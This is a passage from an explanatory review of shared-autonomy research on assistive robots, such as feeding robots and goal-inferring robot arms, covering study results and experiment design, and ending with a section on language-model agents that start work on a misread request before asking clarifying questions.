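Such small groups could easily miss a real preference. Suppose the difference between a person's ratings of two modes has a standard deviation of one point on the five-point scale. With ten people, a simple paired test would detect a true average difference of half a point only about 29 percent of the time. It would detect a difference of a full point 80 percent of the time. The studies therefore give no good evidence that people wanted more autonomy, but they don't show that people were indifferent to it.

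The design also favoured the low-autonomy mode, because the researchers had tuned the robot so that the person's choices always worked and had put all the deliberate errors in modes where the robot made a choice. One participant thought autonomy was better for most things, but wanted the robot to ask how to proceed after a failure.

Severity of impairment made a clearer difference. The six people with greater mobility limitations gave significantly higher ratings than the other four on the autonomy questions (p < 0.03). With groups this small, one or two people could account for much of the gap.

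The robot held and moved the fork in every mode, so the studies varied who made the choices, not who did the work. Steering the arm the whole way was hardly practical. One participant with access to a similar arm said it took about 45 minutes to pick up a piece of fruit and bring it to his mouth that way, while the average trial took 1.5 minutes.

Another participant called feeding "a huge thing" to be able to do on their own, but disliked going step by step. They wanted to give one command and have the robot decide everything else except its speed. For this participant, eating on their own seems to have meant eating without a caregiver, even if a machine did nearly all the work. An assistant that takes over the movement does not necessarily take away the independence the person wants.

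### A robot taught by its user

The household survey by Yang and colleagues supports the same conclusion. It described four robots: one that the user steers, one that a professional steers remotely, and two autonomous ones, one taught by the user and the other programmed by the manufacturer. The researchers recruited all 21 participants through an American university, and 18 of them were women.

The robot that users had taught, which acted alone, scored 2.5 out of 5 for users' sense of agency, compared with about 1.4 for the robot steered remotely by a professional. The taught robot probably scored higher because the user had decided in advance how it should behave. Participants liked being able to teach, test and correct it. Trust in the professional raised the estimate for the remotely steered robot to 2.6, about the same as for the taught one.

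The descriptions also differed in ways that could explain part of the taught robot's advantage over the manufacturer's. Participants read that they could take over the taught robot with a controller if they disliked what it did, and that the manufacturer's robot might start chores without a command if it detected a need. Their low ratings of the manufacturer's robot may therefore reflect a dislike of unrequested help as well as of someone else's program.

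The preference for steering on risky tasks extended from the allergic child's snack to fetching medication. For both, people ranked the manufacturer's robot last.

Risk explains less of people's preferences for two other tasks, feeding a dog and playing a board game with an ill mother while the user was away. People again most often gave first place to the robot they steered themselves, but many of their reasons were social. One wanted the robot that "best represents me," and others thought the mother would be less lonely if a human controlled the robot. These answers resemble those of the man who wanted to feed his own dog, although the user in the survey was away from home and could not do the task in person.

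### Ten meals at home

How much people want to do themselves can also change from one meal to the next. *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot with adjustable autonomy. By default, the robot waited for the user's approval between stages of a bite, but the user could let it continue automatically, pause it at any time, or steer it directly.

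Five people with motor impairments each ate a meal with a feeding robot in a cafeteria, office or conference room, as did a community researcher who has quadriplegia and helped develop the system. The community researcher then used it at home for ten meals over five days. The robot autonomously picked up at least 80 percent of bites in five of those meals and autonomously brought at least 80 percent to his mouth in six. In the others, he combined automatic movements with steering the robot himself.

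One participant steered the feeding robot mostly when its automation failed. In poor light the robot had trouble detecting his face, and he did not want it to bring the fork near his eyes by itself. Steering the fork to his mouth took many commands until he changed the arm's resting position so that he could do it with one button, which turned a single joint. He wanted to be able to step in, but he did not want to do every part of the work. When the researchers discussed letting him tell the robot about obstacles around him, he said, "Totally automate that."

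He enjoyed using the robot at dinner, when he was eating for pleasure. At breakfast and snack time he felt he should be working, and the meal felt rushed. The robot was slow. In the campus meals, the median bite took between 1 minute and almost 2.5 minutes, depending on the user, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. The outcome was the same at breakfast and dinner, but he valued feeding himself at that pace more in the evening.

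The study had one participant, a man who had helped design the robot, and researchers were present at every meal. He said that without them he would have taken a bite, worked for half an hour and taken another. The study did not compare the robot with one whose autonomy he could not adjust, so it shows how he used the options but not how much they improved his meals.

### Feeling in control without giving commands

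All of these systems let people make choices or intervene. In *Control Without Control*, Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues (2026) argue that people can feel in control without giving explicit commands if an autonomous robot responds to their natural behaviour. They call this implicit control, and base the argument on comments from users of two feeding robots.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of these systems. The user wears a throat microphone and glasses with a motion sensor, which pick up head movement, chewing and speech. Software estimates how many seconds remain until the user will want a bite. The robot moves toward the user's mouth if the estimate is at or below a threshold, and stops if it is above.

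Fifteen people without impairments compared a feeding robot that used wearable sensors with one that waited for them to open their mouths and another that fed them every 45 seconds. They felt about as much in control with the sensors as with the mouth-open signal, and when eating alone they reported significantly less physical work. Thirteen of the 15 ranked the sensors first overall. Two people with impairments also tried the sensors at home and rated their control highly. One chose the least assertive threshold and the other chose the most assertive.

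The estimates were not very accurate. Their average error was 2.83 seconds, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. People may have felt in control because the robot stopped when they talked or chewed, even if it predicted the exact moment poorly.

The other system, CRAFTT, adjusted the robot's speed and how close it came based on facial expressions, head movement and gaze. Gupta and colleagues analysed comments from its 26 users, all without impairments, along with those from the WAFFLE study. Among the comments that touched on control, 11 of 15 about WAFFLE and 13 of 15 about CRAFTT described feeling in control when the robot responded to the person. A single researcher coded the comments from each study, starting from themes the team expected to find. Members of the team had also built the systems.

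In the WAFFLE study, participants also practised beforehand and learned that talking, chewing or moving their heads would stop the robot. They could then do these things on purpose, so the cues may have worked partly as commands. Some participants preferred the mouth-open signal because it was explicit, and some felt they had to stay unnaturally still for the sensors.

Even so, the results are good evidence that fewer commands need not mean less control. They are weaker evidence about people who want to do the task themselves, because participants compared ways for a robot to time their bites, and feeding themselves was not one of the options.

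### Whether the assistant could infer the wish

One response to unwanted delegation is to treat the wish to do a task as part of the goal. The assistant would replace "dinner" in its list of possible goals with "dinner that the person cooks" and "dinner that someone cooks for them," and update its belief in each using Bayes' rule. The rule doesn't require a goal to be an object or a place. Unwanted delegation would then be an ordinary inference error, in which the assistant chose the wrong goal from the list.

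There is often evidence of which tasks people want to do themselves. They may say so, or start doing the task. The man with the feeding robot had different wishes at breakfast and dinner, so the time of day could also help. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (2025) describes a robot that estimates how willing a person is to help with a shared task. In one simulation, a refusal lowered the estimate to 0.25, and the robot took over all but two of the steps.

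The main objection is that people often behave the same way whether or not they want help. Someone chopping carrots may love cooking or may have nobody else to do it. If they would chop the same way in either case, watching them doesn't change the assistant's belief about whether they want help.

Offering help can provide better evidence, but only if people refuse because they want to do the task themselves. Suppose that people who want to chop refuse 80 percent of offers, and people who would like help refuse 20 percent. If the two groups are equally likely at first, a refusal raises the probability that the person wants to chop to 0.80. If the robot is so clumsy that even people who would like help refuse 60 percent of offers, a refusal raises that probability only to 0.57. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* also cautions that people may turn down help once without rejecting it for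 good, and may accept it without benefiting.

People's wish to do a task themselves can also change during the task. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025) describes people repeatedly changing which parts they did and which they left to an AI. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), 15 of 16 participants agreed that an assistant's unrequested help matched what they were trying to do. Yet one felt pressure when it responded while they were still forming a thought, and another said that it was already a step ahead. The help fit their goals, but at those moments they still wanted to do the thinking themselves.

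Even asking before helping can be unwelcome. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) reports two experiments in which 761 and 571 people imagined receiving help with a work presentation. Unrequested AI help threatened their sense of competence and independence more than help they had asked for did. Offering help first was not significantly less threatening than simply providing it. The scenarios were written and involved work that others would judge, so people may mind an offer to chop carrots much less.

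An assistant that knows a person wants to do a task must also give that wish enough weight. *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (Merlo, Lagomarsino et al., 2026) describes a robot that lets people choose their own steps in a shared task. The robot multiplies several costs for each step and does the available step with the lowest positive product. If the person says they want to do a step, one of its costs is 100 instead of 1. Steps involving an object the person is handling get a cost of zero, which blocks the robot from doing them.

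If the person does a step incorrectly, however, the robot applies a penalty of 0.001 so that it can correct the error. Ignoring a smaller adjustment for distance, a step the person asked to do then has a penalty of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which is less than that of a step they expressed no preference about. Once they put the object down, the robot would prioritise redoing their step. This makes sense if the aim is to finish the job, but someone practising a skill would probably want another try.

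### Few direct measurements

Most direct evidence about which tasks people want to keep comes from surveys. *Why Automate This?* (Ray, Li and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,949 people's ratings of how much they wanted a robot to do various activities with national data on how Americans spend their time and how they feel. Among household activities, people least wanted to automate preparing food and drink, although it took the most time. They were much keener to automate cleaning the kitchen afterwards.

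People tended to want less automation for activities associated with greater happiness (a correlation of −0.36), while the time spent on an activity had almost no relationship with the desire to automate it (0.03). The automation ratings and the happiness data came from different people, so the correlation does not show that the people who enjoy cooking are the ones who would refuse a cooking robot. The lowest rating also meant "less beneficial," so people may have chosen it because they doubted that a robot would be useful.

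In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 Americans to each consider nine tasks that an AI agent might do and report both their concerns and their preferences. People wanted less automation when they worried that it would reduce their personal fulfilment. Many were happy for AI to do much of the work if they stayed involved or kept the final decision. The tasks were again imagined, and people might answer differently after an AI had done them for a week.

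Experiments are scarcer and less direct. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people preferred AI teammates that let them contribute meaningfully, but wanting to contribute to a team's result is not quite the same as wanting to do a particular task. A direct test would offer people an assistant that does a task as well and as quickly as they do, in the way they would choose. If people still did the task themselves, neither poor help nor a wish for finer control would explain the choice. None of the robot experiments described here made that comparison.

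## Telling inference errors from interaction-design errors

An assistant that always guessed right would still annoy someone who wants to cook their own dinner. Much of the recent work on shared autonomy nevertheless aims at better guesses, through new kinds of evidence, longer lists of goals and faster updates. The thesis behind this work is that better goal inference would fix assistance. It rests on three premises:

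1. People's complaints come from wrong guesses.
2. Better guesses are possible.
3. People would accept the help once the guesses were right.

The thesis would follow if these claims were true without exception, but if each is true only of some complaints, interfaces and people, better inference will fix only part of the problem.

### Complaints and wrong guesses

Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Zero-Shot User Intent Recognition in Shared Autonomy*, varied the information an assistant had about the possible goals and kept almost everything else the same. Their system, VOSA (vision-only shared autonomy), builds its list of goals from a depth camera on the robot's wrist. An object detector counts the objects in view, and a clustering algorithm sorts the camera's points into that many groups. The centre of each group becomes a possible goal.

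The comparison system, SAG (shared autonomy with known goals), used the same rules for inference and blending but got its list of objects the person might want from the researchers. Despite its name, SAG still had to infer which of those objects the person wanted, so it could guess wrong even with a perfect list.

Both systems give each object g a score:

c(g) = 0.3 × (u · a) + 0.7 × e^(−d)

Here u is the user's command, a is a full-speed step toward the object, and d is the distance to it. The system helps the user toward the object with the highest score, and α, the robot's share of control, rises with that score to a maximum of 0.8. If d is in metres, an object 10 centimetres from the hand scores 0.63 from distance alone. A full push at right angles to the object leaves the score at 0.63, and a push directly away from it lowers the score only to 0.33. The system therefore helps the user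 toward a nearby object on the list almost regardless of their commands.

Eighteen people from a university campus, with an average age of 25, used VOSA, SAG and direct teleoperation in random order. The researchers did not tell them which version was running. Each person did three tasks:

- In the pick-and-place task, they moved two objects onto pedestals, and SAG had a complete list.
- In the shelving task, they put drinks on a shelf while another person unloaded more groceries, so SAG's list started out right and went out of date.
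- In the "deceptive" task, they grasped an object that stood behind and between two others, and SAG's list contained only the other two.

With a complete list, the two assistants performed about equally well. VOSA was significantly faster than direct teleoperation (p = 0.03) and came within 10.5 percent of SAG's time, or about 8 seconds. People used the joystick much less with either assistant than with teleoperation. The questionnaires showed no significant differences. As many people preferred teleoperation as VOSA, and slightly more people preferred SAG.

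The missing goal changed this completely. In the deceptive task, SAG did significantly worse than both VOSA and teleoperation, and nobody preferred it. One person complained, "The robot is stuck in an infinite loop!" as the help switched back and forth between the two listed objects. These are the average ratings for that task:

| Rating, out of 7 | Direct teleoperation | SAG | VOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
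| Recognised the objective | 2.44 | 2.05 | 5.05 |
| Helpful | 2.06 | 1.83 | 5.16 |
| Trustworthy | 4.33 | 2.06 | 5.06 |
| Frustrating | 1.61 | 5.28 | 2.11 |
| User felt in control | 5.78 | 4.06 | 4.67 |

The two assistants used the same inference rule, blending and speed, so the goal missing from SAG's list is the most likely cause of the extra frustration with SAG. This is good evidence that wrong guesses can cause strong complaints. But we can learn little from it about how many complaints they cause in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the task to be easy by hand and hard for SAG. Besides improving SAG's list of goals, they could have lowered α from 0.8 to 0.1, which would have made the same wrong guess a minor nuisance.

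In the shelving task, the out-of-date list did little harm. Both assistants were significantly faster than teleoperation, and VOSA was not significantly faster than SAG, taking 1.7 percent less time. People still rated VOSA higher for recognising the task (5.88 against 5.05) and for helpfulness (6.11 against 5.00), so they seem to have noticed its better guesses even though these saved almost no time. Across the three tasks, people repeated six failed attempts: three with SAG, two with teleoperation and one with VOSA.

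Wrong guesses explain some complaints very well but hardly explain others. In the comparison by Fu and colleagues, the favourite assistant inferred goals best but also took the smallest share of control, and most people ranked SAPS last even though they had told it their goal.

### Where better guesses could come from

In 2022, Aronson and Admoni, in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, worked out when a joystick gives an assistant enough evidence and when it cannot. They measured the quality of help by its regret, the loss from taking an action instead of the best one for the person's true goal. With two possible goals and a user who follows the standard model with β = 1, they showed that once a mistake is costly enough,

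expected regret ≤ R_max / (1 + e^(R_min) / (N − 1))

N is the number of commands the user can choose from, R_min is the regret of the least bad mistake, and R_max is the regret of the worst one. For N = 4, R_min = 2 and R_max = 4, the limit is about 1.16. If every regret triples, it falls to about 0.09. Larger regrets lower the limit because, under the model, users make worse mistakes exponentially less often, and a user who gives the best command shows the assistant what to do.

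This result is encouraging for ordinary joystick inference, but it assumes that the user can give the best command, which modal control often prevents. Suppose the hand is again at (0, 0), the cups are at (−1, 2) and (1, 2), and the joystick moves the arm in one direction at a time. A forward push brings the hand closer to either cup than a sideways push does, so a sensible user pushes forward regardless of which cup they want. The push is therefore no evidence of which cup that is, although the arm would already be moving diagonally if the goal were known.

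The missing evidence does no harm while reaching either cup requires the same motion, such as turning the gripper to face forward, or at (0, 2), where the person has to push left or right and so reveals the goal. It matters only in between, when the best motion depends on the goal but the best available command is the same for both cups. The user in this example is steering perfectly, so the assistant needs another source of evidence, since a better model of human error would not improve its guess.

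Aronson and Admoni tried inferring goals from eye movements, since people usually look at things before reaching for them. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, twelve people worked from home, using a borrowed laptop, joystick and eye tracker to steer a robot arm in a laboratory. They had to grasp one of two cups, moving the arm along one axis at a time. Both cups required the same forward movement and gripper tilt, but the sideways movement and the gripper roll needed to match the handle depended on the cup. Each person did four trials without assistance, then four with each of three assistants, which inferred the goal from the joystick, from gaze, or from both. All three assistants used the same hedging rule to turn their inferences into help.

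The belief based on the joystick rose smoothly during a trial, while the belief based on gaze usually stayed at 0.5 until the person first looked at a cup, then jumped close to 1. Of the 47 trials that combined the two signals, 21 had a prediction from gaze within 20 seconds, nine had one later, and 17 had none. Trials with an early prediction were significantly shorter than trials with the joystick alone (p < 0.008), and people spent a smaller share of the time steering. As the analysis had predicted, sideways help began sooner in these trials, while forward help was the same as in the others.

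However, the researchers did not assign people to look early. Someone who looks at a cup within 20 seconds may also be more decisive or better at the task, which would shorten the trial anyway. Comparing whole conditions avoids this problem, and in that comparison the combined assistant was no better than the joystick-only one. Early glances may have helped in some trials and misleading glances may have done harm in others, but the study does not show how much of each occurred.

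Gaze alone was significantly slower than either alternative. In 35 percent of trials with gaze inference, people never looked at a cup in a way the software could use. Wrong predictions were worse than missing ones. If someone glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it, and the person then watched the gripper and that cup to avoid a collision. The software counted those looks as more evidence for the wrong cup. One participant compared it to "trying to hold onto a slimy eel." Some participants gave up and took the cup the robot was heading for.

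Better guesses are therefore possible, but a more accurate formula cannot recover a goal that the person's commands never expressed. New evidence can supply the missing information, but it also introduces new sources of error.

### Whether people accept correct help

Even with the correct goal, an assistant may not satisfy its user. People in Kim and colleagues' study were no more satisfied when the robotic arm fetched objects they had selected than when they steered it themselves. Collier and colleagues gave the software the goal, and people still felt less in control as α rose. A bad route probably doesn't explain this, because the researchers placed the objects where a straight path would not run into the arm's joint limits.

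The ratings from VOSA's deceptive task show a similar split. Users rated SAG 3.67 points more frustrating than teleoperation, and VOSA removed 86 percent of that difference. They also rated their feeling of control 1.72 points lower with SAG, and VOSA restored only 35 percent of that loss. The differences in control were not significant, so the 35 percent figure is very rough, but it suggests that correcting the assistant's guess can remove most of the frustration without restoring most of the feeling of control.

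Three of the 18 people preferred direct teleoperation in all three tasks. They rated their trust in it at 6.0 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for SAG and 4.0 for VOSA. They also pushed the joystick more than average, although the practice session had encouraged everyone to trust the robot when it was doing the right thing. With 18 people, the share of similar users who would always choose teleoperation could be from about 4 to 41 percent. Since both assistants sometimes guessed wrong, these three people may have been rejecting unreliable help rather than help in general. A few users of BRACE, the system in *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms*, also preferred no assistance, although users overall rated BRACE highly.

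By contrast, the students in Dragan and Srinivasa's study all favoured aggressive help on hard tasks when it was correct. The premise therefore holds for some people and tasks but not all.

### Five questions about a failure

When an assisted trial goes badly, five questions help to find the cause:

1. Was the belief wrong? The software's log gives its belief at each moment, and researchers can compare this with the goal the person had at that time.
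2. Was the route to the right goal wrong? A sign of this is that the person keeps pushing against the help while the belief is correct.
3. Was control shared badly? The same guess and route might have caused no trouble if the robot had taken a smaller share or started later.
4. Was the guess hidden? Researchers can pause a trial and ask the person which goal the assistant is pursuing.
5. Was the help wanted? Offering direct control at no extra cost would show whether the person would rather have it.

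Several causes can combine in one failure. A wrong belief is an inference error, while badly shared control and a hidden guess are interaction-design errors. The other two causes are harder to classify. The misplaced bite in the feeding study would have caused trouble even if the robot had known the person's goal, but the fault lay in the robot's perception, not in how it offered help. Unwanted help is an inference error only if the assistant's list of possible goals includes the person's wish to do the task themselves.

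The table applies the questions to six studies:

| Study and condition | Wrong belief | Wrong route | Badly shared control | Hidden guess | Unwanted help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dragan and Srinivasa, aggressive help, wrong target | Yes | Does not apply | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Javdani and colleagues, hedged grasping | Unclear | Yes, for one user | Possibly | Possibly | Unclear |
| Kim and colleagues, automatic mode | No | Unclear | Possibly | No | Unclear |
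| Aronson and Short, cups | Yes | Does not apply | Probably | Possibly | Unclear |
| Fu and colleagues, SAPS | Probably not | Probably | Probably | Unclear | Unclear |
| Belsare and colleagues (2026), silent assistance | At times | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Rarely |

The last column is nearly empty because few studies measured whether people wanted help at all. The entry for SAPS is "probably not" because a robot can misinterpret a spoken goal. Most of the other uncertain entries come from studies that changed several things at once or did not report what the assistant had inferred when people objected.

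### Four ways to isolate a cause

The most direct test is to give the assistant the true goal. Any failure that remains is not an inference error, though the test doesn't show whether it was caused by the route, the way control is shared, the display or the offer of help. Where α, the assistant's share of control, depends on confidence, giving the assistant the goal also makes it help sooner and more strongly. People may then perform better because the help starts earlier, or feel worse because there is more of it. To separate these effects from the effect of having the right goal, researchers could record how α rises in ordinary trials and replay the same rise with help toward the true goal.

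How the assistant learns the goal also matters. Asking people to say their goal aloud, as with SAPS, adds a step that ordinary joystick users don't have. Assigning the goal avoids this, but people may care less about reaching a cup that someone else picked.

Researchers can also make the guess wrong on purpose, as in the study of timid and aggressive help. If two designs receive the same wrong guess, comparing the results shows how much harm the guess does under each. The test cannot show how often such guesses occur. Staged errors may also be harsher than real ones. Software often confuses goals that lie in similar directions, so wrong help does little harm at first, and the user can often correct the guess by steering more. In Aronson and Short's cup study, steering could not have made the software choose a cup, because neither cup was on its list of possible goals.

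A third kind of experiment keeps the inference method the same and changes only the display. When Belsare and colleagues did this in 2026, the guesses still improved because the new display changed how people steered. Such an experiment therefore measures the display's total effect, including its effect on the guesses. To isolate the display's effect on trust, researchers would have to make the guesses the same in both conditions, for instance by giving the assistant the true goal.

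Other studies of displays also changed the software. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024), people gave significantly fewer commands when the robot communicated its belief, and those who used it in person preferred having that communication. But as Belsare and colleagues point out, the system also changed how the robot learned, so the display may not account for the whole effect. BRACE's interface highlighted the inferred goal and showed how much assistance the person was receiving. Its good ratings could come partly from these displays and partly from its inference and control.

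The remaining test changes the input signal and holds the assistance fixed, as Aronson and Admoni did with gaze. It measures how much a new signal helps a particular assistant, but not how much it would help one that combined the signals differently, such as by ignoring gaze once the joystick became informative. A new signal can also change people's behaviour if they begin to use it deliberately. That was probably uncommon in the gaze study, since eight of the 12 participants did not notice that any version responded to their eyes.

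### Why the two kinds of error do not add up

An assistant's failures can be divided into a part due to inference and a part due to the interface only if changing one doesn't affect the other. The software infers goals using p(u | g), the probability of a command u given a goal g, but the interface also affects which commands people give, so their behaviour follows something closer to p(u | g, interface).

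The example with the hand at (0, 0) shows how large the effect can be. When the joystick controls one axis at a time, everyone pushes forward and the belief stays at 0.5. If the joystick allows diagonal pushes and the inference software stays the same, a single push straight at the right cup raises the belief in that cup to 0.88 under the cosine model used earlier.

Aronson and Admoni mention a system by Gopinath and Argall that starts the joystick in a mode where the person's first movements can distinguish the goals. A display also makes the goal easier to infer when it prompts someone to push more distinctly toward the cup they want.

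The robot's help also changes the behavior from which it infers the user's goal. Someone who pushes only to offset part of the assistance can appear to want a different goal. In the gaze study, the arm's wrong movement determined where people had to look, and their gaze then reinforced the wrong guess. Reducing the robot's share of control could weaken either feedback loop, improving the guesses as well as limiting the harm from bad ones.

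Some failures can therefore be fixed in either of two ways. The late sideways help at (0, 0) would disappear if the assistant knew the goal, so it is an inference error by definition, but it would also disappear if the joystick could move diagonally. Researchers who count the failures each fix would remove and then add the two counts will count this one twice.

### A two-by-two experiment

An experiment can measure this overlap by varying both the source of the goal and the interface. The assistant either infers the goal or receives it from the researchers, and the interface is either plain or improved, for example by a box around the object the assistant is pursuing. Each participant uses all four combinations, in a varied order. The arm, the tasks and the way α rises during a trial stay the same.

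Let T stand for the average completion time. The interaction is the time saved by knowing the goal with the plain interface, minus the time saved by knowing it with the improved one:

interaction = (T inferred, plain − T known, plain) − (T inferred, improved − T known, improved)

The figures below are invented to show three patterns that such an experiment might find. All times are in seconds.

| Invented pattern | Inferred, plain | Inferred, improved | Known, plain | Known, improved | Interaction |
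|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedies overlap | 40 | 26 | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| Remedies are separate | 40 | 26 | 24 | 10 | 0 |
| Remedies need each other | 40 | 38 | 34 | 20 | −12 |

In the overlapping pattern, giving the assistant the goal saves 16 seconds with the plain interface, and improving the interface saves 14 seconds when the assistant has to infer the goal. Doing both saves only 20 seconds rather than 30, because either change alone would recover the same 10 seconds. The better interface saves 4 seconds even when the assistant knows the goal, so those 4 seconds cannot come from better guesses. The other 10 seconds probably do come from better guesses. If so, the software's log should show that, when the assistant has to infer the goal, its belief matches the person's goal more often with the better interface.

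When the two remedies act separately, the reductions they produce add up, and a team could work on inference and the interface independently. A negative interaction could arise if people let go of the joystick only when the assistant's guess is right and they can see that it is right. A team that tested either remedy alone would then find little benefit and might abandon both.

The choice of measure can create or hide an interaction. If the arm needs at least 20 seconds to reach the cup, no combination of remedies can go below that, and this limit alone will make the remedies seem to overlap. In the separate pattern, knowing the goal saves 16 seconds with either interface, but that is 40 percent of the time with the plain interface and 62 percent with the improved one, so the interaction appears in proportions but not in seconds. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results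 and use a task hard enough to leave room for improvement. They should also analyse ratings of control and trust separately, since these may follow a different pattern from time.

Completion times cannot show whether people wanted the help. To find that out, the experiment would need to include a direct teleoperation condition and end by letting participants choose any of the versions for a few more trials.

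An interaction also takes more people to detect than a simple difference, because it combines the random variation from four averages instead of two. Suppose each person's average time in each condition varies independently with a standard deviation of 10 seconds. A study would need about 18 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-second difference between two conditions, and about 34 to have the same chance of detecting a 10-second interaction. With 12 people, the chance of detecting that interaction is only about one in three.

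## Language-model agents that act on a wrong reading of a request

A language-model agent can interpret a request in many ways, while a robot arm at a table has only a few places to move. Someone who types "tidy up the report" may want the typos fixed, the sections reordered or ten pages cut to five. The agent can start on any of these immediately, and the person may not find out which one it chose until the work is done.

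### From the joystick to the request

In the comparison with robots, the request replaces the joystick input, its possible readings replace the objects on the table, and starting work replaces reaching. Bayes' rule then becomes

p(reading | request) ∝ p(request | reading) × p(reading)

If people who want typos fixed and people who want cuts are equally likely to type "tidy up the report," the wording doesn't favor either reading. So if 70 percent of the people who might send this request want only the typos fixed, the agent should assign that reading a probability of 0.7.

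The agent can also ask. Let p be the probability of its most likely reading, W the loss if it acts on that reading and is wrong, and c the cost of a question. If the answer would settle the matter, asking is worthwhile when

(1 − p) × W > c

If the agent's reading of the request has probability p = 0.7 of being right, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would be more than 3.3 times as bad as asking a question. Premature commitment here means starting work when asking would have been worthwhile, much as a robot arm can start helping the user toward one cup too soon.

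Language-model agents differ from assistants that help a person steer a robot arm in three ways. The person steering an arm sends commands continuously, and each one can correct the assistant's belief about the goal, whereas an agent may receive nothing more after a written request unless it asks. The possible readings of a request are also open-ended, so the agent has no complete list of goals among which to divide probability. Finally, the user can see an arm heading for the wrong cup, but an agent may finish a report, or email it to someone, before the user sees anything.

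A user can convey in one message, such as "Cut it to five pages," what might take many pushes of a joystick. The agent therefore needs that message before it does work that would be hard to undo.

### The first guess, the questions and the start of work

Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, modelled this as the kind of hidden-goal problem that a hedging robot faces. In each of up to 15 turns, a model could either message the user or start work, which ended the conversation. The three settings were shopping for a particular product, professional work such as drafting a letter of intent, and command-line tasks.

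Another language model played the user. It was given the true task but began with a vague request and revealed more as the conversation went on. For a toy excavator, the vaguest opening request was "I need something to keep him busy."

To find out what each model believed, the researchers had it rank 15 candidate tasks after every turn, in a separate conversation so that the list would not give anything away. Let r be 1 if the true task is at the top of this ranking and 0 if it is at the bottom. The score for a conversation is then

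score = 1.5 × (r₁ + Δr) − 0.02 × T

Here r₁ is the model's first guess, Δr is how far the true task rose or fell in the ranking during the conversation, and T is the turn at which the model started work. A model can do badly because it guesses poorly at first, learns little from the conversation or starts work too soon. Each place in the ranking is worth about 0.11 points and each turn subtracts 0.02, so another turn raises the score if it moves the true task up by at least a fifth of a place. A busy user might set a larger penalty for each turn.

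The researchers tested three versions of GPT-5.4, two Gemini 3 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, five sizes of Qwen3.5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1. The table gives results for some of these models when the simulated user's first request was vague. The last three columns show how often the model ranked the true task first when it started work. A random ranking would put it first 6.7 percent of the time.

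| Model | Average turn when work started | Shopping | Professional work | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 to 2 | 12.9% | 22.1% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 to 6 | 12.6% | 31.6% | 34.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 to 6 | 13.9% | 40.0% | 61.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 to 9 | 15.8% | 25.3% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 6 to 9 | 53.9% | 27.4% | 29.3% |
| Average of all 14 | | 22.0% | 27.6% | 32.2% |

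A model that started early in one setting also started early in the others. When Dai and colleagues ranked the 14 models by timing, the correlation between any two settings was at least 0.92. But waiting longer did not guarantee a better result. The two Qwen models in the table had conversations of about the same length, yet one identified the right product more than three times as often. GPT-5.4's shopping score implies that it ranked the true product about eighth of 15 on average, the same as random ranking would.

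These failures had little to do with skill at the task. When the shopping request was fully specified, all 14 models scored between 81 and 88 percent. However, the researchers ran the models with step-by-step reasoning switched off or set as low as possible, and the models might ask more questions if allowed to reason more.

The stable timing held across different kinds of task but not across different kinds of user. When simulated users began with more specific shopping requests, GPT-5.4 waited an average of 10.2 turns before starting, instead of one or two. With 25 real people, who were describing something they had already bought, it waited 11.9 turns. It is unclear why more specific requests would make a model talk for longer.

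### People in the assistant's place

In a further test, 50 people took the model's place and asked a simulated user questions about one of five products. They identified the right product 48.0 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent for the best model and about 25 percent for the median one. Dai and colleagues conclude that people outperform all the models, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the gap between people and the best model is roughly −7 to 29 percentage points, so it is uncertain whether people outperform that model.

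People did worse than every model on the score that also credits near misses and penalizes turns, averaging 0.64 against 0.70 to 1.10. They named the exact product more often, but when they missed, they probably ranked the correct one low. Some may not have ordered the other 14 products carefully.

When the models made their own guesses after reading conversations that people had held, their median success rose from about 25 percent to 49.5 percent. The models could use the information once they had it, so their main weakness was in getting it from the user.

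Reinforcement learning, with the same kind of score as the reward, improved Qwen3.5-9B slightly on shopping, from 15.2 to 23.6 percent. It changed the model's confidence more. The share of conversations in which the model was confident and wrong fell from 53 to 19 percent, mostly because it became unsure rather than correct. That is still useful if the agent asks when it is unsure.

### When the usual inference stops working

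A good assistant infers some details instead of asking about everything. If someone says "stack three green blocks, then build a stack next to it," most listeners would make the second stack three blocks high too. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models notice when such inferences are unreliable for a particular speaker.

Models built block structures from the instructions of two scripted speakers. Each speaker gave 20 instructions, 12 of which left out a colour or number. "Pragmatic Pia" left out a detail only when it matched the previous structure, but the details "Literal Lisa" left out matched it in only a third of cases. The model received the intended structure after each attempt.

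In one version of the experiment, models rated their confidence from 1 to 4. On incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1 was 0.6 points less confident with Lisa than with Pia, Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.28 points less confident, and Claude Opus 4.5 was 0.1 points less confident. All three stayed confident when Lisa's instructions were complete. People's confidence differed more between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions than any model's did.

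In another version, models could ask one question per instruction. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question lost 5. A wrong structure therefore scored 20 points less than a correct one, so by the earlier rule asking was worthwhile when the chance of being wrong was above one in four. That chance was close to zero with Pia and two in three with Lisa.

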